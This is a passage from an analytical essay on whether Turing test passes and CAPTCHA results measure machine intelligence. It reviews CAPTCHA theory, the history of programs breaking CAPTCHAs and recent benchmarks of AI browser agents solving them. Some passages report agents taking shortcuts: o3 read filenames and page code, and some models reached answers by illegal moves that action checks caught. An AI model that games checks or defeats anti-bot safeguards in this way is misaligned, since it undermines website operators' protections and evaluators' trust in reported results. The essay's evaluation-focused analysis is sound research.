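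On this account, a pass is modest evidence that becomes stronger when other results agree with it. Jones and Bergen take a similar view, though they don't conclude that the models are intelligent. They value the test as a complement to fixed sets of questions, because a model may have memorised the answers to those, while an interrogator can follow up on a weak reply. But agreement between results adds less than it appears to if they share a flaw, as when the same trick works every time.

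Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmark results are flawed evidence because developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material. They also say that programs have passed the Turing test by relying on superficial cues and gullible judges. Their example, Eugene Goostman, is a poor one because its supposed pass was never convincing. GPT-4.5's dependence on a slangy persona would have been a better example.

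Critics' main objection to treating a pass as evidence of intelligence is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people. The pigeons could do this with new pictures, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human evaluators, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

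A different process may still be intelligent, as Block allowed with his Martians. The news study is more persuasive because the process it describes leads to a recognisable fault, overconfidence. But the researchers found that fault by examining what the models wrote in harder cases, so it is a reason to test behaviour more widely rather than to abandon behavioural tests. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes similar unevenness in systems that exceed people at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail elementary-school problems.

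Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, makes a more radical objection. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for intelligent behaviour in people, but that we have another for language models, because we know they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. In his view, their behaviour would be evidence of intelligence only if this mechanism couldn't fully account for it. So he thinks a model is just as likely to pass whether or not it is intelligent, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 1.

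This sets a standard that no machine could meet, since every machine works by some mechanism. If neuroscientists fully explained human conversation in terms of nerve cells, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that our concept of intelligence comes from people, so their intelligence isn't in question. But if we know only that a model predicts text, we know what its developers trained it to do but not how it does it. A system might predict the next line of a proof by recalling a similar proof or by working out the mathematics. Leon Bergen makes a related point in Johnson's article when he says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

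The same question arises with the proofs that language models have found for some open problems in mathematics, including some posed by Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute these proofs mainly to rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and add that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. Even so, memorised answers could more easily produce five minutes of small talk than a correct new proof, so such a proof is better evidence of intelligence than a pass in the Turing test.

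## CAPTCHAs as problems that people solve and programs do not

The inventors of the CAPTCHA wanted their test to be hard to pass by a trick. In 2003 von Ahn and colleagues set out to design puzzles so that anyone who wrote a program to pass them would also have solved a problem that had defeated AI researchers.

Von Ahn and colleagues accepted that nobody could prove a CAPTCHA secure outright, because if the human brain works like a program, then a program that passes the test already exists. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptography called reduction. Some encryption systems depend on the unproven assumption that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. A cryptographer can prove that anyone who breaks such a system could also factor the numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an unsolved AI problem, so that any program that broke the CAPTCHA could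 also solve that problem.

### The definitions

Under the first definition, a test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the population would pass it with a probability greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people would each have a more than 90% chance of passing. Only experiments can establish such figures, which may differ between groups. Colour-blind people, for instance, might do badly on a test that requires telling colours apart.

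An AI problem has three parts, written P = (S, D, f). S is the set of possible puzzles, D is a probability distribution that fixes how often each puzzle comes up, and f gives the right answer to each. For Yahoo's CAPTCHA, S contains every distorted image the generator can draw, D describes how often it draws each one, and f matches each image with its word. At least some people must be able to solve the problem. A program A is a (δ, τ) solution if it never takes longer than τ and is right with a probability of at least δ:

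Pr[A(x) = f(x)] ≥ δ, for a puzzle x drawn from D.

A problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

An (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is a test that meets two conditions. It must be (α, β)-human executable, and there must be a way to turn any program that passes it with a probability above η into a (δ, τ) solution of some (δ, τ)-hard AI problem.

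Hardness in this sense depends on what programs can do and what researchers believe at a particular time, not on a mathematical proof. A test can therefore stop being a CAPTCHA when somebody writes a better program, even if its puzzles stay the same. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They thought this was less of a problem for CAPTCHAs than for encryption, because an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for years, while a CAPTCHA only has to stop the programs that exist when the visitor answers it.

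Cryptographers can respond to faster factoring by using longer numbers. A CAPTCHA has no such setting, but a website can ask for several puzzles. Suppose a person solves each puzzle 90% of the time and a program 30% of the time, and success on one puzzle doesn't affect the next. If the website sets five puzzles and requires at least four correct answers, the person passes 92% of the time and the program 3%. Repetition can widen any gap in this way, but a gap half as large can require about four times as many puzzles. Repetition doesn't help if the program solves the puzzles as well as the person does.

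### What the reduction guarantees

For the puzzles that websites used, the theorem's reduction is almost trivial. The AI problem behind Yahoo's CAPTCHA is to read words that Yahoo's generator has distorted, and a program has to do the same thing to pass the CAPTCHA.

Von Ahn and colleagues also described a CAPTCHA with a more interesting reduction. The visitor sees an ordinary image and a distorted one, and must decide whether the second was made from the first. A program that did this well could find the original of any distorted image by comparing it with every image in the collection. But errors build up over many comparisons, so with 1,000 images, a program that passed the CAPTCHA 99% of the time would be guaranteed to find the right original only about 5% of the time. That is still far better than the 0.1% it would get by guessing if all the images were equally common. The inventors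 called this CAPTCHA somewhat impractical, and a program that always answers "yes" passes it half the time.

### The argument that either outcome is a gain

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not anyone breaks it. Websites can use it to tell people from programs until a program breaks it, at which point someone has solved an AI problem and the solution should be useful elsewhere. A program that undid image distortions could help a museum curator identify the painting in a visitor's photograph, or help copyright owners find altered copies of their pictures. A fast factoring method, by contrast, would be useful mainly for breaking codes. Von Ahn and colleagues also hoped that CAPTCHAs would lead even malicious programmers to advance AI.

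An early test of both halves of the argument came in 2002, when two researchers in Berkeley broke Yahoo's CAPTCHA. In the SIAM News article *Up to the Challenge*, Manuel Blum, one of the CAPTCHA's inventors, said he was grateful, particularly because they had used a very general technique. Yahoo's Udi Manber was pleased as an academic, but said that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

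The first half depends on the assumption that an unbroken CAPTCHA protects a website, which is true only up to a point. A spammer can solve the puzzles by hand, pay other people to do it, or offer them something else they want in return. A CAPTCHA that no program can solve makes abuse harder but not impossible. A website can also be vulnerable because of how it handles the answers, however hard the puzzle is.

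The second half assumes that a program that breaks a CAPTCHA has solved a useful problem. But a spammer's program can try thousands of times, so it doesn't need to be right very often. A program that solves one puzzle in ten may be enough to defeat a site's protection, yet it advances AI very little, because a program that misread nine words in ten would be useless for almost anything else. Even a program that is nearly always right may be exploiting a peculiarity of the puzzle generator or may have learned only one narrow task, and CAPTCHAs have been broken in both ways.

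### Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy

The Berkeley researchers, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, tested their work on two CAPTCHAs. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo used, showed a single distorted word on a cluttered background. Gimpy, a harder version, showed ten words overlapping in pairs, and the visitor had to name any three. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* reports that the researchers' best program read 176 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images correctly, or 92%. It passed Gimpy in 33% of 24 trials, though it got at least one word right in 92% of them. Mori and Malik considered a 33% pass rate enough to make Gimpy useless as a barrier.

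This was a fairly good result for the theory. The program compared the shapes in the image with stored shapes, and Mori and Malik's project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, reports that the same basic ideas had worked for matching handwritten digits, recognising three-dimensional objects and finding people in pictures. Even people found it almost impossible to identify single letters cut out of a cluttered Gimpy image, although the whole word was clear. On EZ-Gimpy, a program that looked for whole words also did better than one that looked for letters first, which solved 83% of the images.

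The program, however, chose its answers from known lists of 561 words for EZ-Gimpy and 411 for Gimpy, so it could not have read a surname or a made-up word. The images were also flat, with none of the changes in lighting and viewpoint that make real scenes difficult. Moy et al., in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, later raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99%, but both limitations remained. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged having no proof that a program that passed Yahoo's test could read text with other distortions, and they urged attackers to look for general solutions.

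Attackers had no particular reason to follow this advice. In *Breaking Visual CAPTCHAs with Naïve Pattern Recognition Algorithms*, Yan and El Ahmad studied a public CAPTCHA service whose puzzles had resisted a high-quality text-reading program. They broke most types of puzzle 99% to 100% of the time with simple methods that exploited serious design mistakes. Similarly, a student who passes a multiple-choice exam by noticing that the longest answer is always correct has revealed a fault in the exam and may know nothing about the subject.

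Yan and El Ahmad solved an AI problem by the formal definition, because their programs correctly answered puzzles from the generator's distribution, but the problem had only looked hard. The argument that a CAPTCHA is a gain whether or not it is broken must therefore also assume that the easiest way to solve the puzzles is a way to do something useful. A reduction to a problem defined by the same generator cannot guarantee that.

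### Finding letters and reading them

To read a distorted word, a program has to find where each character is (segmentation) and then identify it (recognition). In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard (2004) found that most CAPTCHAs then on the market tested only recognition and were easy to break. The harder ones also required segmentation.

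In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) tested recognition alone by giving a neural network and 44 employees of a software company the same kinds of single distorted characters. They tried seven kinds of distortion and clutter, at levels well beyond what a real CAPTCHA would use. The network did at least as well as the people on all seven. When small ripples along the edges of the letters were at their strongest, the network still identified more than 96% of characters while people did poorly, so making this distortion heavier would have blocked people rather than programs.

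The network could not find the characters itself. Each image contained one character near a known position, and the network had trained on 90,000 examples for each experiment. Chellapilla and colleagues also noted that an attacker using this approach would need a new recogniser for each company's CAPTCHA. Their result is still more informative than a broken puzzle usually is, because it showed which part of the task people did better. They advised designers to make segmentation harder. A decade later, Bursztein wrote in *The End is Nigh* that it was well established that a text CAPTCHA's strength depends on segmentation.

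By then Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google had trained a single network to do both jobs at once, as they reported in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013). They developed it to read house numbers in street photographs. It got every digit right in 96% of the numbers in a public collection, and a version of it helped Google locate close to 100 million addresses for its maps. The researchers then trained a similar network on millions of images from reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, and it correctly transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 new images from the hardest category.

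This is the best example of a CAPTCHA being broken alongside a useful advance, but the advance came first. Google's researchers built the network to improve its maps, then tried it on CAPTCHAs to see how general the method was. The method worked on both tasks, but the network needed new training on a very large set of labelled examples. Even then it could read only one cropped word of up to eight characters, and Goodfellow and colleagues expected the design to work badly on long sequences. They concluded that distorted text was no longer much use as a test by itself, but that reCAPTCHA as a whole was still effective because it also judged visitors by other signs.

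### Image grids

Those other signs complicate the results for image grids, which replaced distorted words on many sites. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reports that a program solved 100% of Google's image CAPTCHAs, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. This means reCAPTCHA eventually accepted the program on every visit, though a visit could include several puzzles. In the final experiment, the program needed 2.7 puzzles on average and a person working under the same conditions needed 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

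The program's object recognition was less impressive than its success rate. When shown a single picture containing one of 13 kinds of object, it named the right kind 82.4% of the time. In puzzles that divide one photograph into sixteen squares, it could look for only nine of the 13 kinds and had to skip the other four. It could classify a picture as a bus, for example, but could not answer questions about where the bus was going.

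Acceptance also depended heavily on things other than the pictures. When the browser carried the history and cookies of a real user, the average number of puzzles before acceptance fell from 8.4 to 2.7. In one early test, the program got through at first, but then reCAPTCHA kept presenting new puzzles until the researchers stopped after almost 200. The program's ability to recognise stairs and motorcycles presumably stayed the same throughout, so even a perfect record would reflect the browser as well as the program's vision.

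### What a solved or unsolved CAPTCHA establishes

Plesner and colleagues suggest that, in a way, a good CAPTCHA marks the boundary between the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent person. Their own program is a counterexample, because it passed a test that was still in wide use even though it was a small object recogniser, far from the most intelligent machine of 2024.

Solving a CAPTCHA shows that a program succeeds at a certain rate on puzzles from one distribution. Showing that it would succeed on others takes separate evidence, such as Google's results with house numbers. In *CAPTURE*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) found that the general vision-language models they tested did poorly across 25 types of CAPTCHA, more than a year after a specialised program had beaten Google's grids. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had described the pattern in 2010, writing that each new CAPTCHA leads to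 new specialised programs and then to another CAPTCHA. They predicted that in 10 or 20 years the puzzles would have to be so hard and general that people would need several attempts.

An unsolved CAPTCHA shows that people do better at it than any program tried so far. The problem may be hard, or few people may have worked on it. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) introduced a CAPTCHA that asked visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. In user studies, people solved 99.6% of the puzzles within 30 seconds. The designers estimated that a computer would have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving a puzzle unless machine vision improved greatly. Random guessing would solve one puzzle in 4,096, so their estimate presumably included safeguards against repeated attempts.

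According to Hugging Face's *The Asirra data set*, computer-vision experts in an informal poll thought a program would struggle to classify more than 60% of single photographs correctly. The formal definition of a CAPTCHA requires this kind of agreement among experts. At a 60% rate, without safeguards, a program's estimated chance of classifying all twelve photographs correctly was 0.6^12, or about 0.2%.

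About a year later, Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* showed that the experts had underestimated what existing techniques could do. With no major advance in machine vision, Golle combined standard classifiers that used only colour and texture, and got 82.7% of single photographs right. That was enough to solve 10.3% of whole puzzles, about fifty times the estimate. His program still made far more mistakes than people did, and he thought Asirra could remain in use if the website limited repeated attempts.

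A CAPTCHA needs a program that can produce puzzles along with their answers, so even if programs could solve every CAPTCHA, people might still be better at many other things. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a CAPTCHA based on understanding text but couldn't build one, since the programs of 2003 were about as bad at writing sensible paragraphs as at recognising them. They considered taking the sensible paragraphs from a secret book, but ruled this out because an attacker who got hold of the book could pass by looking them up.

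## What current systems' CAPTCHA results show about perception

Most programs that broke early CAPTCHAs could do little else. Since 2025, researchers have also given CAPTCHAs to agents, which are general-purpose AI models that operate a web browser. These agents receive screenshots of a page and decide where to click, what to drag and what to type. An agent can perceive the picture correctly and still fail because it clicks slightly in the wrong place or never presses the submit button. A low score is therefore evidence of poor perception only if we rule out these other failures.

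### Seeing a target and acting on it

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) introduced a collection of 225 puzzles of 20 types. The collection excludes distorted text and plain image classification, which simple programs could already solve. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best of nine agents, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, and the next best solved 25%. Each agent attempted one puzzle of each type per run, so a single puzzle counted for five percentage points and small differences between agents mean little.

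All nine agents could pick out a named animal, but none could add up dice, slide a puzzle piece into its gap or click icons in a given order. When asked to put a dot at the end of a path, o3 described the task correctly but kept clicking near the middle of the picture. Luo and colleagues classify this as a perception failure and o3's failure to line up the sliding piece as an execution failure, although either kind could cause a click in the wrong place. In a matching puzzle, o3 relied on image filenames and text in the page's code, so its failure there isn't evidence of how well it could compare the pictures.

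The small open model that Zhang and colleagues trained for CaptchaArena shows more clearly that an overall score can greatly understate a model's perception. Before training, it scored only 11.4% overall because it solved almost none of the puzzles in the 16 types that require a separate action to submit. It solved 56.6% of the puzzles in the four types that submit automatically.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reports that additional software raised the scores of three models on Open CaptchaWorld by 21 to 26 points, to a maximum of 46.8%. Such software does not always help a stronger model. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, describes one that rejected a simple script's correct answer and lost 20 points, while weaker models used the script's answer.

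### Clutter, precision and the record of actions

In *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzle, including typing distorted text, aligning sliders, clicking icons in order and restoring scrambled tiles. The table gives average success rates for the five leading models. The last two columns cover only the eight families for which the researchers could also check the agent's actions.

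| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Plain page, eight families | With action checks, eight families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Four of these models scored 100% on distorted text, and Grok 4 scored 98%. On icon sequences, the five scored between 22% and 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read all the text but solved only about a third of the puzzles overall, so success at reading distorted letters is a poor guide to performance on the other puzzle families. The researchers found that weak models often misread the picture, while mid-level models identified the right target but clicked or dragged imprecisely. The strongest models mostly failed when they had to keep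 track of a sequence or a changing board.

A cluttered page surrounds the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading content, so the agent first has to find the right part of the screen. Most of the leading models lost eight to eleven points on these pages. GPT-5.4's average barely changed, but its score on sliders rose from 69% to 100% while its score on rearranging a board fell from 62% to 26%. There is no obvious reason clutter would make a slider easier, so differences within a single puzzle family may not mean much.

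Song and colleagues also made five of the families harder, for example by demanding more precise alignment or using candidates that looked more alike. On those five, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98% to 62%, GPT-5.4 from 79% to 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 74% to 24%.

With action checks, a correct answer counts only if the recorded actions fit the intended way of solving the puzzle. The agent must have interacted with the page, its clicks and drags must look plausible, and every change to the puzzle must follow the rules. With these checks, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to third. Its success rate fell from 98% to 10% on sliders and from 97% to zero on scrambled tiles.

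The models presumably saw the pictures just as well under this condition. Song and colleagues conclude that the checks test a separate ability to carry out a valid process. That conclusion is reasonable where an agent reached the answer by an illegal move. But requiring drags to look plausible partly tests humanlikeness, since a program that moved a slider to exactly the right place in an unusual way would have solved the same visual problem.

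### Why 40% and 90% are not points on one scale

Open CaptchaWorld and HLL use different puzzles, so o3's 40% on the first in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6's 90% on the second in June 2026 do not establish that agents more than doubled their ability in a year. HLL includes distorted text, which Open CaptchaWorld left out as too easy, and those puzzles alone contribute ten points to Claude's average.

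CaptchaArena allows a fairer comparison because Zhang and colleagues made new puzzles of Open CaptchaWorld's 20 types. People did about as well on the new puzzles as on the old ones, while the three commercial models scored between 49% and 69%. Agents have therefore probably improved a good deal on these types. The size of the improvement is uncertain because CaptchaArena's agents had to work with raw screen positions, while the earlier agents used software that helped them identify buttons and other parts of the page.

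Researchers can also choose puzzles that current agents fail. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle of an older type that asks for a named animal. The researchers then designed 27 new families of puzzles, including counting holes, judging shadows and recognising shapes that appear only through movement. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, but the best agent, which used GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%.

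This gap results partly from how the researchers selected the puzzles. They kept a puzzle family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. The result shows that people do far better than agents on some simple screen tasks, but not how common such tasks are. More reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. Some failures again had more to do with acting than with seeing. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent pressed the submit button without ever trying to drag a piece.

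Results for newer models are just as uneven, and text CAPTCHAs evidently vary widely in difficulty. *DarKnight* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved less than half of a set of heavily defended text CAPTCHAs from the dark web, although the older Opus 4.6 had typed every text in HLL correctly. Several other models exceeded 80% on a less heavily defended set.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs (Lausson, *« I'm Not a Robot »*, 2026). The levels require much more than perception. Players have to draw a perfect circle, park a car and repeat a sequence from memory, according to the Chinese news article *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (凤凰网, 2026).

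That same week, Anthropic published a transcript in which one of its most powerful models failed an ordinary CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model looking for the odd shape out and doubting each of its conclusions until the puzzle expired. One completed game and one expired puzzle are too few to establish either model's success rate, but they show that judging a model's perception from a single success or failure would be misleading.

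### Rankings that change with the puzzle

If CAPTCHA scores ranked systems by intelligence, the order should stay roughly the same from one puzzle to the next. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared people with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model (7 billion parameters) tuned separately for each of 20 types of puzzle. The table shows some of the results for a single attempt.

| Puzzle | Tuned model | People |
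|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three image grid | 96% | 88% |
| Distorted words | 98.5% | 84% |
| Telling colours apart | 99% | 88.5% |
| Classic distorted characters | 32% | 92% |
| Swapping jigsaw tiles | 1.5% | 80.5% |

The model scores higher than people on the distorted words but much lower on the classic characters. Both tasks involve reading distorted letters, so neither score measures reading ability in general. The first two rows do not show that a 7-billion-parameter model is more intelligent than a person.

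The small model's score on distorted words also depended almost entirely on tuning. The untuned model solved only 2% of them even with two attempts, while GPT-4o solved 92%. After tuning, the small model outscored GPT-4o on this puzzle but still solved almost none of the jigsaws.

The comparison with people changes again when both get five attempts. People then solved all the image grids, 99% of the distorted words and 99.5% of the classic characters, while the tuned model solved 98%, 99.5% and 33%. The model lost its lead on grids, kept a negligible one on words, and still failed on most of the characters. People's errors seem to have been mostly slips that they could correct on another try, whereas the model kept failing on the same images.

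### How people do on CAPTCHAs

People often do worse on CAPTCHAs than you would expect from a test meant to be easy for humans. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 paid online participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. In the main study, 1,000 people each solved ten. Half knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs, while the rest thought they were testing account-creation forms. The researchers compared the participants' results with the success rates that other studies had reported for programs.

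| Puzzle | People's time | People's accuracy | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 85% |
| hCaptcha image puzzle | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 seconds | Not available | 96% |
| Arkose rotation and selection games | 18–42 seconds | Not available | Not available |

The programs and the participants solved different puzzles, so the comparison is only approximate. The researchers gave each image of distorted text to three people, and the human figure is how often their answers agreed, not how often they were correct. Agreement rises to between 73% and 93% if capital and small letters count as the same, so many of the disagreements were about capitals.

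Solving times also varied for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Participants who were filling in account forms took about 27% longer on average. Older participants were slower by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 4.5 seconds between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old. Education made no clear difference. *Dazed & Confused* found that practice helps too, with people taking 35% longer on their first reCAPTCHA checkbox than on their tenth.

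These figures cover only people who finished. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 30% of those who started gave up, and they may well include the people who find CAPTCHAs hardest.

A blind person can't solve an image grid, a deaf person can't solve an audio puzzle, and someone who is both blind and deaf may have no puzzle they can solve. Audio is slower even for people who can hear it. An earlier study that Searles and colleagues cite found an average time of 28.4 seconds for audio and 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be a particular burden for disabled users and suggest offering alternative formats.

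A blind person's failure on an image grid is not evidence about their intelligence, because they never received the information needed to solve it. The formal definition of a CAPTCHA allows for such failures, since it doesn't require that everyone be able to pass. Similarly, an agent that receives occasional still screenshots may miss a shape that is visible only while it moves, however well its model can reason.

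### Passing without solving a puzzle

Many websites now judge visitors by more than their answers. Song and colleagues note that verification systems often use mouse and touch movements. Some also use signals from the visitor's device. Google's reCAPTCHA showed far fewer puzzles to Plesner and colleagues' program when its browser carried a real user's history and cookies. These checks are widespread. Zhang and Zhou report that reCAPTCHA accounts for about 90% of 11.3 million websites with CAPTCHAs. Searles and colleagues inspected 200 popular websites and found 12 that mentioned a CAPTCHA in their code but showed visitors nothing to solve.

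In a user study by Searles and colleagues, Google let 85% of participants through after one click on a checkbox at the easier setting, and 71% at the stricter one. The paper lists this range as human accuracy on the checkbox, next to 100% for a program. But the remaining participants had also clicked the box, and Google then decided to show them pictures as well, perhaps because of something about their browser or behaviour.

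A pass on such a website may therefore show only that the visitor looked like an ordinary customer. A program with poor vision could pass by using a trusted browser, and a person who sees well might face several puzzles because they were browsing privately. A researcher would have to know whether a puzzle appeared and whether the answer decided the outcome before treating the result as evidence of perception.

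*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of the test as economic, meaning that the task should be easy for a person and expensive for software. A website owner may not mind if a CAPTCHA poses no hard AI problem, since checking a visitor's history can also make abuse more expensive.

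## Why a pass or a win rate is not a quantity of ability

The Turing test and the CAPTCHA separate people from machines, and either could do so perfectly without showing how able a particular machine is. A password similarly separates the members of a club from strangers without measuring anything about them. People often read the results as amounts of intelligence, but a model that wins 73% of its Turing test games is not necessarily more intelligent than one that wins 56%.

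### What a measurement needs

To measure something, we need some idea of what it is. The score should rise when there is more of it, and a ten-point difference should mean roughly the same thing anywhere on the scale. The score should stay about the same if we change the examiner or replace the questions with others of the same kind. We also need to be able to compare scores between systems and between years.

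We can start with a vague definition of intelligence if the test's readings behave consistently. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) point out that people built thermometers before anyone knew exactly what temperature was. They think most tests of intelligence, whether for people, animals or machines, are at the same stage. But the liquid in an early thermometer did rise as the room got warmer.

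Reliability is how consistent a test's results are. If one teacher gives an essay 45 and another gives it 70, their marking is unreliable. Validity is how well a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. If a school measured its pupils' heads every week, it would get nearly the same figures each time. Those figures would be valid for choosing hat sizes but not for ranking the pupils' intelligence.

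In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) rated eleven proposed tests and definitions of machine intelligence on twelve properties. They called a test valid if it measures intelligence rather than some related quantity, informative if it gives a number or a set of numbers, objective if it doesn't depend on judges' opinions, and "fundamental" if it doesn't have to change as technology does. They also wanted a test to work for everything from very low to superhuman intelligence.

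The ratings also appear in Legg and Hutter's longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The Turing test gets a "no" on eight properties, including informativeness, range, objectivity and being fundamental. It gets a "yes" or "debatable" on the other four, which are validity, taking account of learning, being fully defined, and practicality. They admit that some ratings are open to dispute. One of the eleven proposals is their own, and it gets a "no" only on practicality.

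### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's criticisms

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected that the Turing test measures humanity instead of intelligence, gives no graded score, is impractical, and needs a human judge.

The first criticism is about validity. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mention a canine version of the Turing test, in which dogs are both the judges and the standard of comparison. A person would presumably fail it, much as a helicopter fails French's seagull test.

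The same researchers accept that successfully imitating an intelligent being is enough to show intelligence, but they object that the difficulty of an imitation isn't proportional to the intelligence of whatever is being imitated. A machine that recites a million digits chosen by tossing coins would be very hard to imitate, but it isn't clever. So even if a perfect imitation of a person shows intelligence, a slightly better imitation doesn't necessarily show slightly more of it.

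Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called the test impractical because it was getting easier to cheat and took a long time to give reliable results. It is slow because each game produces only one verdict. To distinguish a model that wins 50% of its games from one that wins 55%, a researcher would need about 1,560 games with each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At five minutes per game, with an interrogator and a human witness in each, the games would take 520 hours of people's time. This objection is weaker than the others because a slow measurement can still be a good one.

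Relying on human judges makes the test less reliable. Legg and Hutter mention a case in which judges took a real person for a machine, one of them because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Using more judges helps with individual mistakes, which partly cancel out, but not if most of the judges share the same mistaken expectation, as many of the Finnish interrogators did about colloquial language. An automated judge would give more consistent verdicts, but the test would then show whether a machine can fool that program.

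### Does a win rate supply the missing score?

Researchers now report Turing test win rates, which can take any value from 0% to 100%, and Jones and Bergen used them to compare several machines. The criticism that the test gives no score therefore looks out of date, but it is hard to say what quantity a win rate measures.

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without a persona prompt and 73% with one. A page of instructions roughly doubled the win rate without making the model more intelligent, so the score measures the model and its instructions together. Ranking the models themselves would require finding the best instructions for each, and no one can be sure of having found them.

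With the same persona, LLaMa won 45% of its games among undergraduates and 65% among Prolific participants. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it presumably came from differences between the two groups of people, who served as both interrogators and human witnesses.

A win rate can miss most of the difference in ability between two programs. GPT-4o won 21% of its games without a persona, and ELIZA won 23%, although GPT-4o can translate between languages and write working programs and ELIZA can do neither. Similarly, in the two-party experiment reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, interrogators judged GPT-3.5 to be human in 20% of games and ELIZA in 22%.

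Someone might think the problem is the percentage scale, on which a rise from 50% to 60% may not mean the same as a rise from 85% to 95%. Chess has a solution to this. The Elo system converts results into ratings, so that a given gap in rating always predicts the same share of points. If a player scores a share *p* against an opponent, the rating difference is

400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest using such ratings to compare large numbers of machines. The table shows the ratings the formula gives for Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, with the average human witness set at zero.

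| Machine witness | Win rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | +173 |
| LLaMa with persona, Prolific | 65% | +108 |
| LLaMa with persona, undergraduates | 45% | −35 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | −100 |
| ELIZA | 23% | −210 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | −230 |

This scale is better, but the results are just as odd. GPT-4o is still level with ELIZA, and the persona prompt raises GPT-4.5's rating by 273 points. A chess player rated that far above an opponent would expect to score 83%.

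A rating also assumes that the competitors can be put in order, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show how this can fail even for very simple programs. They use matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The player called the predictor wins if the choices match, and otherwise the other player, the evader, wins.

Suppose that, as a predictor, program A always plays 1, while B and C both open with 0. From the second round on, B repeats its opponent's opening move and C plays the opposite of that move. As an evader, each program plays the opposite of the move it would make as a predictor. Over a long match in both roles, B beats A and draws with C, but A beats C. If these results measured a quantity of ability, C would beat A as well. In the Turing test, machines compete only against people, so the published win rates can't show whether the machines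 would rank in the same order against each other.

### Comparing results across years

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe complained that even the results of two consecutive contests could not be compared. ELIZA provides a rough check on this because its rules are fixed, so it can't have improved between contests. Melting ice provides a similar check for thermometers, since they should all give the same reading in it.

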